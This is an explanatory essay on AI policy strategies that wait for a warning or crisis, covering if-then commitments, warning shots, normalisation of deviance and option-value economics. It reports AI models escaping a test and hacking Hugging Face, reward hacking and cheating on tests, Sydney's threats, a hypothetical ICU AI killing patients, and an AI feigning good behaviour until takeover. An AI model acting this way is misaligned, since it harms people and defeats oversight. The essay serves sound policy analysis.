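# AI safety strategies that wait for a warning or a crisis

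## The three strategies and what each waits for

AI policy deals largely with harms that have not yet happened. General-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write software, answer advanced scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and a capable enough system might escape its operators' control. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and how soon they could come. Some people want strict rules now, while others would hold back the strongest measures until there is a disaster, a near miss or a worrying test result.

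Strategies that wait for a warning or a crisis take three main forms. Under wait-and-see regulation, a government delays binding rules until harm or clearer evidence appears. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule to take a stated protective step if a stated sign appears. A pre-drafted policy is a bill, treaty text, emergency power or action plan written before a crisis for use after it. All three depend on a warning, meaning any observable sign, short of the catastrophe itself, that a serious AI danger is real or near.

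### The evidence dilemma

The problem behind these strategies is usually called the "evidence dilemma". The term comes from a series of scientific assessments that governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the danger of delay more starkly, warning that mitigation might no longer be possible after a sudden leap in capability.

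Evidence comes slowly, partly because the tests developers run before releasing a model do not reliably predict what it will do in the world, and models have become better at telling a test from real use. Developers also keep to themselves much of what they know about how they trained their systems and what went wrong along the way. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

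Regulators can act too early or too late. As an example of acting too early, Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) cites the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser describe how authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. Acting too early is easier to reverse than acting too late to stop a pandemic, because a legislature can repeal a bad law but can't undo a pandemic. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser do concede that rules tend to persist.

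Developers face the same dilemma. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers reject "observe and mitigate" for severe harms because conclusive evidence would come too late. They also acknowledge that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire. They therefore propose preparing now for some risks and deferring others until they know more about the capabilities involved.

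### How the strategies differ

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024) is a clear official statement of wait-and-see regulation. Ministers accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, but only "once understanding of risk has matured". They argued that acting sooner would deprive the country of some of the technology's benefits and leave it less able to adapt. In the meantime, existing regulators would apply five general principles, a central team would monitor risks across government, and the new AI Safety Institute would evaluate advanced models. Ministers also sketched binding duties for the few companies building the most capable systems. But their condition for legislating set no measurable threshold at which anyone would have to act. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues report in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*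 (2026) that the next government pledged to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting US investment.

If-then commitments try to settle in advance when developers must act. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, sets out the basic form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development where necessary to get them ready. The sign that brings the commitment into effect is called its trigger. Most existing examples are in safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies say which capabilities require which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Regulators could enforce the same kind of rule by law. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when a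 dangerous capability will arrive can agree to the same commitment, since the safeguards are required only once it does. Even someone who thinks it will never arrive can sign, expecting to pay for little more than testing.

The case for pre-drafted policy rests on a bleaker view of politics. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, argue that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the wealth of private developers make binding global coordination close to impossible for now. A crisis might open a policy window, a short period in which a policy that was politically impossible can pass. They want governments to prepare for one with treaty texts that contain agreed red lines, formal crisis mandates for AI safety institutes, and technical means of shutting a model down. They cite a precedent from environmental law, in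 which negotiators had a full draft of an amendment phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a class of industrial chemicals, years before the political agreement that produced the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

| | Wait-and-see regulation | If-then commitment | Pre-drafted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it waits for | Harm, or clearer evidence of risk | A stated sign, usually a test result | Political attention, usually after a crisis |
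| What people do meanwhile | Research, monitoring, use of existing law, voluntary measures | Test models and prepare the safeguards | Draft texts, negotiate, build crisis institutions |
| Who acts when the sign appears | Legislators and regulators | The developer, or a regulator enforcing the rule | Ministers, agencies or treaty members with authority in the crisis |
| Is the response fixed in advance? | No | Yes, at least in outline | The text largely is, but its adoption is not |

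The bottom row matters most in practice. Under wait-and-see regulation, legislators have to recognise the danger, devise a response and agree on it, all after the sign has appeared. With an if-then commitment, much of the response has already been devised and, in theory, agreed, so what remains is to detect the sign and keep the promise. A pre-drafted policy is largely devised but still needs agreement, which depends on who is in charge at the time. Authority tends to concentrate in a crisis, which lets officials get past the usual vetoes, but Chatham House warns that the response fragments or stalls where others contest that authority.

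Real policies mix the three strategies. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend domestic emergency powers with trigger conditions set beforehand, which amount to an if-then commitment by a state. In 2024, Britain relied on companies' voluntary promises while it waited to legislate.

### One dangerous model, three responses

Suppose a developer trains a model that might be able to guide someone with no background in biology through making a biological weapon. By the end of 2025, there was already worrying evidence about this risk. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. It is harder to establish whether such knowledge would make a novice dangerous. Researchers test this with "uplift studies", which compare people using an AI model with people using only the internet. Early studies found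 little or no effect, but they had few participants, who may not have been representative. A later study found that AI helped substantially with harmless tasks that stand in for steps in acquiring a weapon. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, because participants would have to make the weapon, and treaties and security laws restrict even approximations of it.

A government following wait-and-see regulation would consider this evidence unsettled. It would fund more studies, have its institute test new models, and rely on existing laws against biological weapons. It would impose new duties on AI developers only after much better evidence or an attack. Because the best evidence is off limits, there is a fair chance that in this case the government would end up waiting for an attack.

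Under an if-then commitment, the model's developer would have named the danger beforehand. In the Carnegie Endowment's worked example, the trigger is a model's ability to give a malicious person enough advice to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where determined users would reliably fail to extract that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. If it can do neither, it should not deploy or even keep the model. These measures can start before anyone is hurt. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule the danger out. The weakness is that a voluntary commitment binds only the company that made it, and once another developer publishes the weights of a comparable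 model, no one can recall them.

Wilkinson and colleagues list an AI-assisted pathogen among the crises for which policies might be drafted in advance. Officials could draft a treaty ban on releasing models that can help create one, a power to order a model offline, and a mandate for a technical body to find out what part AI had played. They would propose these measures after an attack, while opposition was weak. The measures would come too late for the people already infected and would serve to prevent a second attack, so they are most useful if the first is small enough to recover from.

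### Acting now, in full or in part

Some people oppose waiting because they think the present evidence already justifies the strongest measures. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think the default course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, including human extinction, and call light government regulation "extremely unsafe". Writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, they want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for monitoring and restricting dangerous AI work. It would lead to an international halt on frontier development until the field has good reason to believe that it can safely resume. Barnett and Scher would not wait for more proof of the danger, but they expect the halt to come only if and when there is the political will. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in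 *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, also oppose waiting and call for a less drastic measure, an international AI agency.

Adaptive policy falls between waiting and acting in full. Institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise their controls. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends this course for public bodies. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser defend the idea in The Regulatory Review, arguing that the choice between a bad rule now and no rule until later is a false one because it assumes that lawmakers get only one attempt.

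Adaptive policy and wait-and-see regulation both leave room for later evidence, but only adaptive policy puts a binding rule in force now. For example, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. These laws impose a modest duty today and produce some of the information that a stricter law would need.

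Winter and Bullock only just count among those who wait, because they oppose heavy regulation for now. But they want governments to spend nearly without limit on expertise, testing facilities and flexible legal powers, and they support transparency laws like California's. They argue that building such capacity takes years, and that a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond in proportion.

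### Why people choose to wait

The most respectable reason to wait is uncertainty. If nobody knows which AI risks are serious, regulators who write rules today may aim at the wrong one, as the railway authorities did. An essay in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that premature regulation and prolonged study are both bad options, but that premature regulation does more damage. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses the financial concept of option value to argue that keeping the power to act later, with better information, is itself valuable. Rinehart also counts more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI, so some rules would apply in the meantime.

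Rules also have drawbacks. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank in Washington, lists the expense of administration and lost output in the short run and, in the long run, products that regulation keeps from being developed. Those losses can include lives. Winter and Bullock believe regulatory barriers to nuclear power, a clean source of energy, have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. They do not conclude that AI needs no rules, since almost everyone would want the government to restrict private ownership of nuclear weapons.

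Uncertainty and cost are arguments that waiting is the better policy. The remaining argument, from Wilkinson and colleagues, is that waiting may be the only policy available for international rules, because governments seldom build durable regimes on foresight alone. Agreement on nuclear safety norms came after Chernobyl, and the Basel III rules for banks came after the financial crisis of 2007–08. Someone can accept this argument, deplore the situation it describes, and still draft treaty text for use after a crisis.

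None of these reasons shows that waiting is safe. Rinehart writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, but this is true only if detection leaves time for prevention. The Google DeepMind researchers defer some risks because they assume that AI capabilities do not usually advance in large jumps, although they accept that the overall pace may increase. For waiting to be safe under any of the three strategies, a warning must at least come before any irreversible harm, and people with the power to act must recognise it and be willing to use that power. The lead time, the interval between the warning and the danger it warns of, must also be longer than the response takes, which may be days for a safeguard that a company has already built but is usually years for a new law.

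## What makes an event count as a warning

An event serves as a warning only if somebody notices it, investigators trace it to AI, and people take it as evidence of a larger danger. When writers on AI safety discuss a "warning shot", a warning in the form of a real incident that does limited harm, they tend to assume that these steps will follow once the incident occurs.

People may miss odd behaviour by an AI system because it leaves traces only in logs that nobody reads, or they may read the logs and think little of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives an example from the weeks before OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the models' activity but decided that the test could go on.

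Tracing an event to AI can take longer than discovering it. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it, as Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Even when everyone agrees that AI was involved, it may be unclear whether the fault lies with the system or with its user, owner or manufacturer. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises this difficulty when discussing how a treaty could safely relax its limits, and cites a database of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Those 211 incidents are good evidence that people misuse AI but much weaker evidence that AI will escape human control.

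### "A conclusion, not a fact"

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, and in some conversations it threatened to kill users or report them to the police, though it could do neither. Microsoft adjusted it, and people joked and wrote songs about Sydney. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern concludes from the episode that there will be no AI warning shots, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

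Gwern responds to people who regard deception or escape by an AI as purely theoretical and promise to care once there is a warning shot. By Gwern's definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot, since people would otherwise call it a disaster, so it will consist of an AI system trying and failing to do something harmful. The attempt looks incompetent and perhaps adorable, like a small child's threat to kill you. Observers who accept the same facts can therefore disagree about whether they show a tendency that would be dangerous in a more capable system or an easily patched bug. According to Gwern, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at the time, took the second view. People who promise to care after a warning shot are then promising to believe in the danger once they see something that convinces them of it, which is why Gwern calls the definition circular.

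Commanders came close to launching nuclear weapons several times during the Cold War. Some people take these near misses as proof that nuclear war was close, and others as proof that it was never going to happen, since no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945.

Two people can read the same event in opposite ways without either making a mistake in logic, because they may have different expectations of what a dangerous world would look like. An event is evidence for a danger to the extent that it is more likely if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that AI is on a dangerous course, which is odds of one to four. The first thinks threats like Sydney's are three times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds rise to three to four, or about 43%. The second would have expected dangerous systems to hurt somebody by now and thinks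 a harmless outburst is twice as likely if AI is safe, so his odds fall to one to eight, or about 11%.

Public arguments about AI risk are often partly about what counts as evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes the positions of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who dismisses the risk of extinction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who expects extinction. Andreessen holds that the arguments for such a risk contain nothing testable, while Yudkowsky describes a specific scenario in which an AI escapes. The paper concludes that they disagree partly about the future and partly about what kind of claim counts as evidence. An incident is unlikely to settle the second kind of disagreement.

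The July 2026 breach prompted a similar exchange. In Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen found one reason to worry more, that the event was earlier and more dramatic than expected, and two reasons to worry less: a Chinese AI model seemed to have done well in defence, and the attack apparently harmed nobody. Cowen thought the net effect was indeterminate. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the Chinese model had only analysed the attack afterwards. Alexander compared taking comfort from the lack of harm to a patient with early cancer relaxing because the first symptom is a mild cough. He argued that once an event shows that a danger exists, what we already know about dangers of that type is a better guide to their severity than the first example.

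Alexander makes the stronger argument here, at least on the narrow point that a single harmless incident is little evidence of what more capable systems would do. But doctors know from millions of cases that cancers grow, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. Alexander relies instead on the steady improvement in AI's abilities. A sceptic might accept that improvement and still doubt that the failures will grow with it.

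Some observers also doubt the source of a warning. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* found opinion divided over whether OpenAI's disclosure of the breach was an admission of fault or a bid for publicity. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* adds that someone who wanted restrictions to stay in place might cause incidents on purpose.

Gwern's argument shows only that an event cannot persuade people who have never decided what would persuade them, which is weaker than its conclusion. People can avoid this problem by naming the observation beforehand, which is the purpose of the trigger in an if-then commitment. The definition is also too narrow, because an incident that killed people, and that nobody would find adorable, could still be a warning of something far worse. But even when people die, nobody may identify the cause.

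### The intensive-care case

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that runs the machines in intensive-care units. The system calculates that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead, and it kills several thousand of them.

The news comes out one hospital at a time. The national press first blames a power cut. An IT worker at another hospital guesses that a bad software update was responsible, and journalists start writing about the poor state of medical technology. The family of one victim, who held an important position, suspects murder. The AI has used different methods in different places, so the early clues do not match, and lawyers favour whichever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has accepted another explanation or lost interest. The AI industry may suppress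 the finding, or people may not believe it. Even if they do, some may argue about whether hospitals should have kept such patients alive. The next such event worries people less because they have heard similar stories before.

Elmore's story is an illustration in which everything goes wrong. In reality, thousands of sudden deaths in intensive care would bring in official investigators, who would look for equipment that the hospitals had in common. But the story is convincing on a more modest point, that the first explanations come from people who each see only part of the event, and that those explanations are hard to change.

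An epidemic would be even harder to trace. Scientists and governments still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen may show no sign that its maker had help from AI. The best evidence might be a chatbot provider's conversation records, which the provider may have deleted or may prefer not to disclose. A government that waits for an AI-assisted attack before it regulates could suffer one without knowing that AI was involved.

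### When failure becomes routine

People can also stop treating a problem as a warning when it keeps happening and nothing terrible follows. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this "normalisation of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from expected performance as normal. Her *System Effects* traces it through the loss of two NASA space shuttles. Challenger broke up in 1986 after a fault in its O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets that had eroded on earlier flights. Columbia was lost in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck it, and foam had been coming loose for years.

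NASA's engineers knew about both problems. Vaughan gives three reasons the signs did not alarm them. Some signs were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less damage or none, and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the fault. Others were weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. And some became so frequent that they looked like proof that the machine was working as predicted. Each safe landing strengthened the belief that the shuttle could fly with these flaws. NASA did halt flights for clear threats such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget did not allow a full analysis of ambiguous ones.

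The agency's safety reviews did not correct the error either. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for data and analysis, so they approved the engineers' judgement at each level. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", though nobody was hiding anything.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations find it hard to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. Later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur went on to take more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions (discussed in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

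Gwern thinks AI users have already gone through this process. When later models could also produce Sydney-like outbursts, people expected them and weren't alarmed. Similarly, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists AI models' years of cheating on tests among the facts that make the July breach look less serious. Those years of cheating could also be read as the warning.

Accident investigators study the anomalies that ended in disaster, and nobody writes up the many harmless ones that engineers learned to tolerate. Engineers are sometimes right to tolerate a familiar anomaly, but a run of safe outcomes feels the same to them whether the system is sound or they have only been lucky.

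### Why ambiguous warnings are likely

Early theorists of AI risk, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mostly expected no visible failure before a catastrophe, because they thought a system capable of taking over would behave well until it was sure to succeed. Recent AI development makes partial failures more likely than they assumed. Developers frequently retrain and replace their models, so a model with its own aims might act before they could alter it, even with a poor chance of success. Models' abilities are also uneven, so one that writes expert code may misjudge people or its own limits and start something it cannot finish. Slow progress would leave more time for such failures, but it is not guaranteed.

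This unevenness is a good reason to expect more warnings, but not clearer ones. It makes failures visible, but it also makes them look clumsy, and people easily dismiss clumsy failures. Anyone preparing for a warning should probably expect it to be embarrassing and disputed.

A different reply to Gwern and Elmore is that a warning need not persuade the public to be useful. Accidents give engineers real failures to study in detail, reproduce under controlled conditions and design against, as air crash investigators already do. The comparison with AI depends on whether engineers can recognise the failures they see. Georgetown University describes a study of airlines, using data from 1990 to 2007, which found that they learned from near misses only when the event fell into a recognised category and people knew that the category had caused accidents before. AI has few such categories, and the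 most worrying failures would be of kinds that have never caused a disaster. Engineers outside the company where a failure happened would also need access to the details.

Elmore's answer is to educate the public first. She compares a prepared mind to a row of dominoes that an event can knock over. She already knew a lot about linguistics and computing when ChatGPT appeared, and it persuaded her that AI more capable than people would arrive in her lifetime. Within months she left her job and started PauseAI US. She recommends teaching people a general outlook on AI risk rather than specific scenarios, because they tend to mistake scenarios for predictions and then miss anything that looks different.

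This advice could lead people to see every AI failure as confirmation of what they already believe. They would then learn nothing from the next failure, and opponents could fairly complain that they had reached their conclusion before seeing the evidence. Preparation works better if it includes saying which events, or how long a period without failures, would count as evidence against the danger they expect.

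### Missed and misdirected warnings

People can miss a warning because they do not notice the event, do not trace it to AI, or see no larger danger in it. They can also take the warning seriously but guard against the wrong danger. This can do more damage than missing the warning, because they then believe they have dealt with the problem.

A warning can lead to the wrong repairs if developers treat a case of misalignment purely as a security flaw. A misaligned system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the July breach "primarily as a security issue". It later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security team would fix the vulnerabilities and seal the test environment. But Axios reports that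 OpenAI also found cases in training where models earned rewards after using unintended methods. Security repairs would not change that training, so the next model might also use unintended methods, and be more skilled at them.

Worried observers can also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. Astral Codex Ten quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who rejected the claim that the breach showed current alignment techniques had failed. Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had not applied those techniques to some of the models involved, in which case the breach did not test the techniques. Shlegeris warned that people who overclaimed might look foolish when more evidence came out.

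People can draw the wrong lesson even from a fatal accident with a known physical cause. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission put most of the blame on managers' decisions and poor procedures. According to Vaughan, the responsible managers moved to other posts or took early retirement, and NASA rewrote its procedures. The commission largely overlooked the outside political and budget decisions behind the pressure to keep flying. NASA also set up a new safety office but did not give it the direct authority the commission had asked for. Seventeen years later, investigators of the Columbia accident found few differences between its organisational causes and Challenger's.

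Developers may also identify the danger correctly and respond by going faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hit all the racers whoever caused it. A warning shot makes each developer expect more damage from a catastrophe. But each would suffer that damage whether its own system or a rival's caused it, so the higher estimate gives it no reason to drop out. If a developer thinks its own system is safer, the higher estimate is even a reason to finish first. In the model, a warning shot slows the race only if it is severe enough to lead to new rules that change the payoffs, such as liability for harm. This result depends on the loser getting almost nothing, which may exaggerate the stakes of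 a real race, but developers do commonly argue that a less careful rival would win if they slowed down.

### Tests for a warning, and for whom

Five questions help in judging whether an event would serve as a warning. They are most useful when people answer them before it happens.

1. Would someone with the power to act hear of it in time? A log entry is no use until it reaches a person who can stop the test or withdraw the product.
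2. Could an outsider establish the part that AI played? This requires records that survive, and a developer that is willing or obliged to hand them over.
3. Is the event more likely if the danger is real than if it is not, in the observer's own estimate? If the observer would draw the same conclusion whatever happened, the event carries no information.
4. Does it resemble anything that people already recognise as a cause of accidents? If not, they may file it as a curiosity.
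5. Would the response that it prompts reduce the larger danger, or only prevent an exact repeat?

The same event can count as a warning to one audience and not to another. When Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened users, some researchers concluded that developers had little control over what their models learned. Most users thought the chatbot was being rude, and Microsoft treated the threats as a product flaw to fix.

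The three strategies also differ in whom the event must reach. Wait-and-see regulation is the most demanding, because the event has to persuade legislators and usually their voters. A voluntary if-then commitment can work if the event persuades a single company, provided the company has defined the trigger so precisely that its staff cannot argue afterwards about what a result meant. People with a pre-drafted policy can use an event that the public only half understands, as long as it draws attention to AI, but politicians may then choose whichever draft best fits the public's first explanation of the event.

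## Wait-and-see regulation and the value of delay

Wait-and-see regulation relies on an event to persuade legislators, and events often fail to do that. Defenders of waiting can accept this and still argue that a government will make fewer mistakes if it waits. Their argument has four premises: legislators will know more later, bad rules are hard to undo, little harm will happen in the meantime, and the government will still be able to act then. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true. For example, legislators may get better evidence only after it is too late to act on it.

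### Rinehart's case against AI bills

Rinehart argues against hurrying to regulate young technologies. People often complain that technology moves faster than the law, which policy analysts call the "pacing problem", and they usually conclude that the law should speed up. Rinehart's argument uses the idea of a "real option" from finance. A company has a real option when it can make an investment later but doesn't have to. If it builds a factory today, it gives up the chance to see next year's prices first. Similarly, a legislature that passes a law today gives up the chance to see which harms appear before it acts. So a bill with small net benefits may not be worth passing yet, because its benefits must also outweigh the lost flexibility.

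Proponents made this argument mostly against bills in US state legislatures. Rinehart (2025), in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*, cites a count of 636 state AI bills in 2024 and another 444 pending by early 2025. One of them, in Texas, would have imposed duties on developers, distributors and users of AI regardless of their size, and created a council that could issue binding rules on "ethical" AI. Companies would have had to update their compliance documents whenever they substantially modified a system, which for a leading language model could mean almost every month. Rinehart preferred to fill gaps in existing law. The attorney general of Massachusetts had announced that the state's existing powers covered AI, and federal agencies had already brought successful discrimination cases over Meta's housing adverts and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's use of algorithms.

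This is a good argument about the harms those bills addressed. A biased hiring tool hurts people one case at a time, a court can order the company to stop and pay compensation, and regulators learn from each case. Waiting a year does little harm, and the government can still act afterwards. But no court could put a catastrophe right. Rinehart answers that such risks belong at the federal level and that existing regulatory tools are robust. The tools Rinehart lists, though, such as consumer protection and product recalls, mostly work after a product has reached the public.

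### Option value and the irreversibility effect

Rinehart uses option value to argue against regulation, but environmental economists first used it to argue for caution. The classic papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners usually compared the expected benefit of building with the expected benefit of leaving the land alone. Henry proved that planners who do this will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk, a result called the "irreversibility effect".

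The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the effect with a forest that could become farmland. Suppose clearing it today is worth 100. Nobody knows yet whether the forest contains anything valuable, so keeping it is worth either 180 or nothing, with equal chances. The average is 90, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favors clearing it. But suppose the owner can find out by waiting a year, but loses one harvest worth 10 if the forest is then cleared. The owner keeps the forest and has 180 if it turns out to be valuable, and otherwise clears it and has 90. Waiting is therefore worth 135 on average, 35 more than clearing at once.

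Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If K is the later value of keeping the forest, C is the later value of clearing it, and E stands for an average over what might turn out to be true, then

option value = E[max(K, C)] − max(E[K], E[C]).

The first term is what the owner gets by choosing after learning the facts, and the second is what the owner gets by fixing the later choice today. The first is never smaller than the second. In the example, the terms are 135 and 90, so the option value is 45, and subtracting the lost harvest leaves the gain of 35. Fisher also shows that this is mathematically the same as the option to postpone an investment in finance, so Rinehart and the environmental economists are using the same idea.

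They want to postpone different decisions. Rinehart treats the law as hard to undo. Someone who thinks an AI system could do permanent damage would treat its release like clearing the forest, and the same formula would then favour restricting the system until more is known.

Pindyck (1998) points out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that environmental policy involves two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. A power station that installs scrubbers to clean its smoke cannot get the money back, which is a reason to wait. But pollution can last for decades or permanently destroy an ecosystem, which is a reason to act before a standard cost-benefit analysis would justify it.

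In Pindyck's basic model, the cost of cutting emissions is entirely unrecoverable and the damage from pollution rises and falls unpredictably. The government should then wait until the damage reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the ordinary break-even level, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the damage and a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the damage must reach twice the break-even level before the government acts.

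Later work also gives some support to waiting. According to Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, the irreversible costs of policy often outweigh irreversible environmental damage in models of this kind. Sims revisited that result for a case with a tipping point, beyond which the damage becomes permanent. This case resembles an AI catastrophe more closely than slowly accumulating pollution does. But *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, quotes draft US federal guidance warning that postponing a rule may be especially costly when the rule protects against irreversible harm.

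For AI, the balance depends on the rule and the danger. Lawfare gives a fair example of a rule that could become outdated: the "compute threshold", which places duties on developers of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, though dangerous models may later need less. But most compliance costs stop once a legislature repeals a threshold, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published. The irreversibility effect therefore favours caution about catastrophic risks, provided they are likely enough to matter, and patience about most of the harms in the Texas bill.

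### Learning while waiting

Waiting has option value only if the person who waits learns something and can still act on it. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if our ignorance cannot be resolved.

Pindyck doubted that time would resolve the main uncertainties about global warming, acid rain or the extinction of species. Estimates of the damage kept changing, and he saw little sign that they were stabilizing. AI may be similar, because the systems change while researchers study them. Researchers who carefully study one model's ability to help a novice make a weapon may learn little about the model that replaces it.

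Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". Some evidence about AI arrives this way, such as the results of laboratory tests before release. But some problems appear only when many people use a system, so opponents of restriction can reasonably reply that restricting AI also delays some of the evidence a government is waiting for.

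Developers hold much of the evidence that does exist. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a paper in economic theory, addresses the problem that the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. The paper looks for the policy that performs best when the regulator can assume as little as possible about how learning will proceed. That policy is a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation. A government using it would not need to trust developers' reports, but would have to act before the evidence was available.

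Winter and Bullock argue that a government that delays regulation must also prepare, or it will lose the option to act later. In a shorter essay, Bullock (2026) says governments should first build powers to gather information, including whistleblower protections and reporting duties, and then the ability to hire and keep experts. He notes that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its US counterpart.

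Bullock expects objections from both sides. People who are confident that strict rules would do more good than harm will want those rules now. Libertarians may think that officials given new powers will find reasons to use them early. He concedes that he cannot rule out abuse, but thinks companies would also prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demanded action. After AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and a defined government response to be in place before the next major incident.

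### Slowing the technology instead of the law

Waiting to regulate AI and waiting to use it are different policies. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents the best-known economic model of waiting to use it. Each sector of the model's economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", in which it turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. In the model, a more capable technology also does more damage.

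A sector should adopt the new technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being caught by a disaster. That loss is the product of the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, the rate at which it would arrive, the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the size of the loss if it could not. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming, and more sectors should adopt the technology. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later, with the most dangerous uses last.

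In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, with an average wait of 20 years if it is. After 20 years without a disaster, that probability has fallen only to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%.

A technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits. Faster growth makes that damage grow faster too, while most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay hardly reduces them. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth should speed up adoption.

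The 60-year figure deserves less weight than the reasoning behind it. The model values a permanent loss by dividing its yearly size by the gap between the discount rate, here 4%, and the technology's growth rate. The loss therefore counts for about 71 times its yearly size at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. A slightly different discount rate would change the result greatly. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution, and note that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse.

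In the model, a disaster that is coming has the same chance of striking each year, so every quiet year is evidence that none is coming. With AI, the quiet years come from less capable systems than the ones people worry about, so they may justify much less confidence than they do in the model. NASA's engineers were too reassured by safe shuttle flights for a similar reason.

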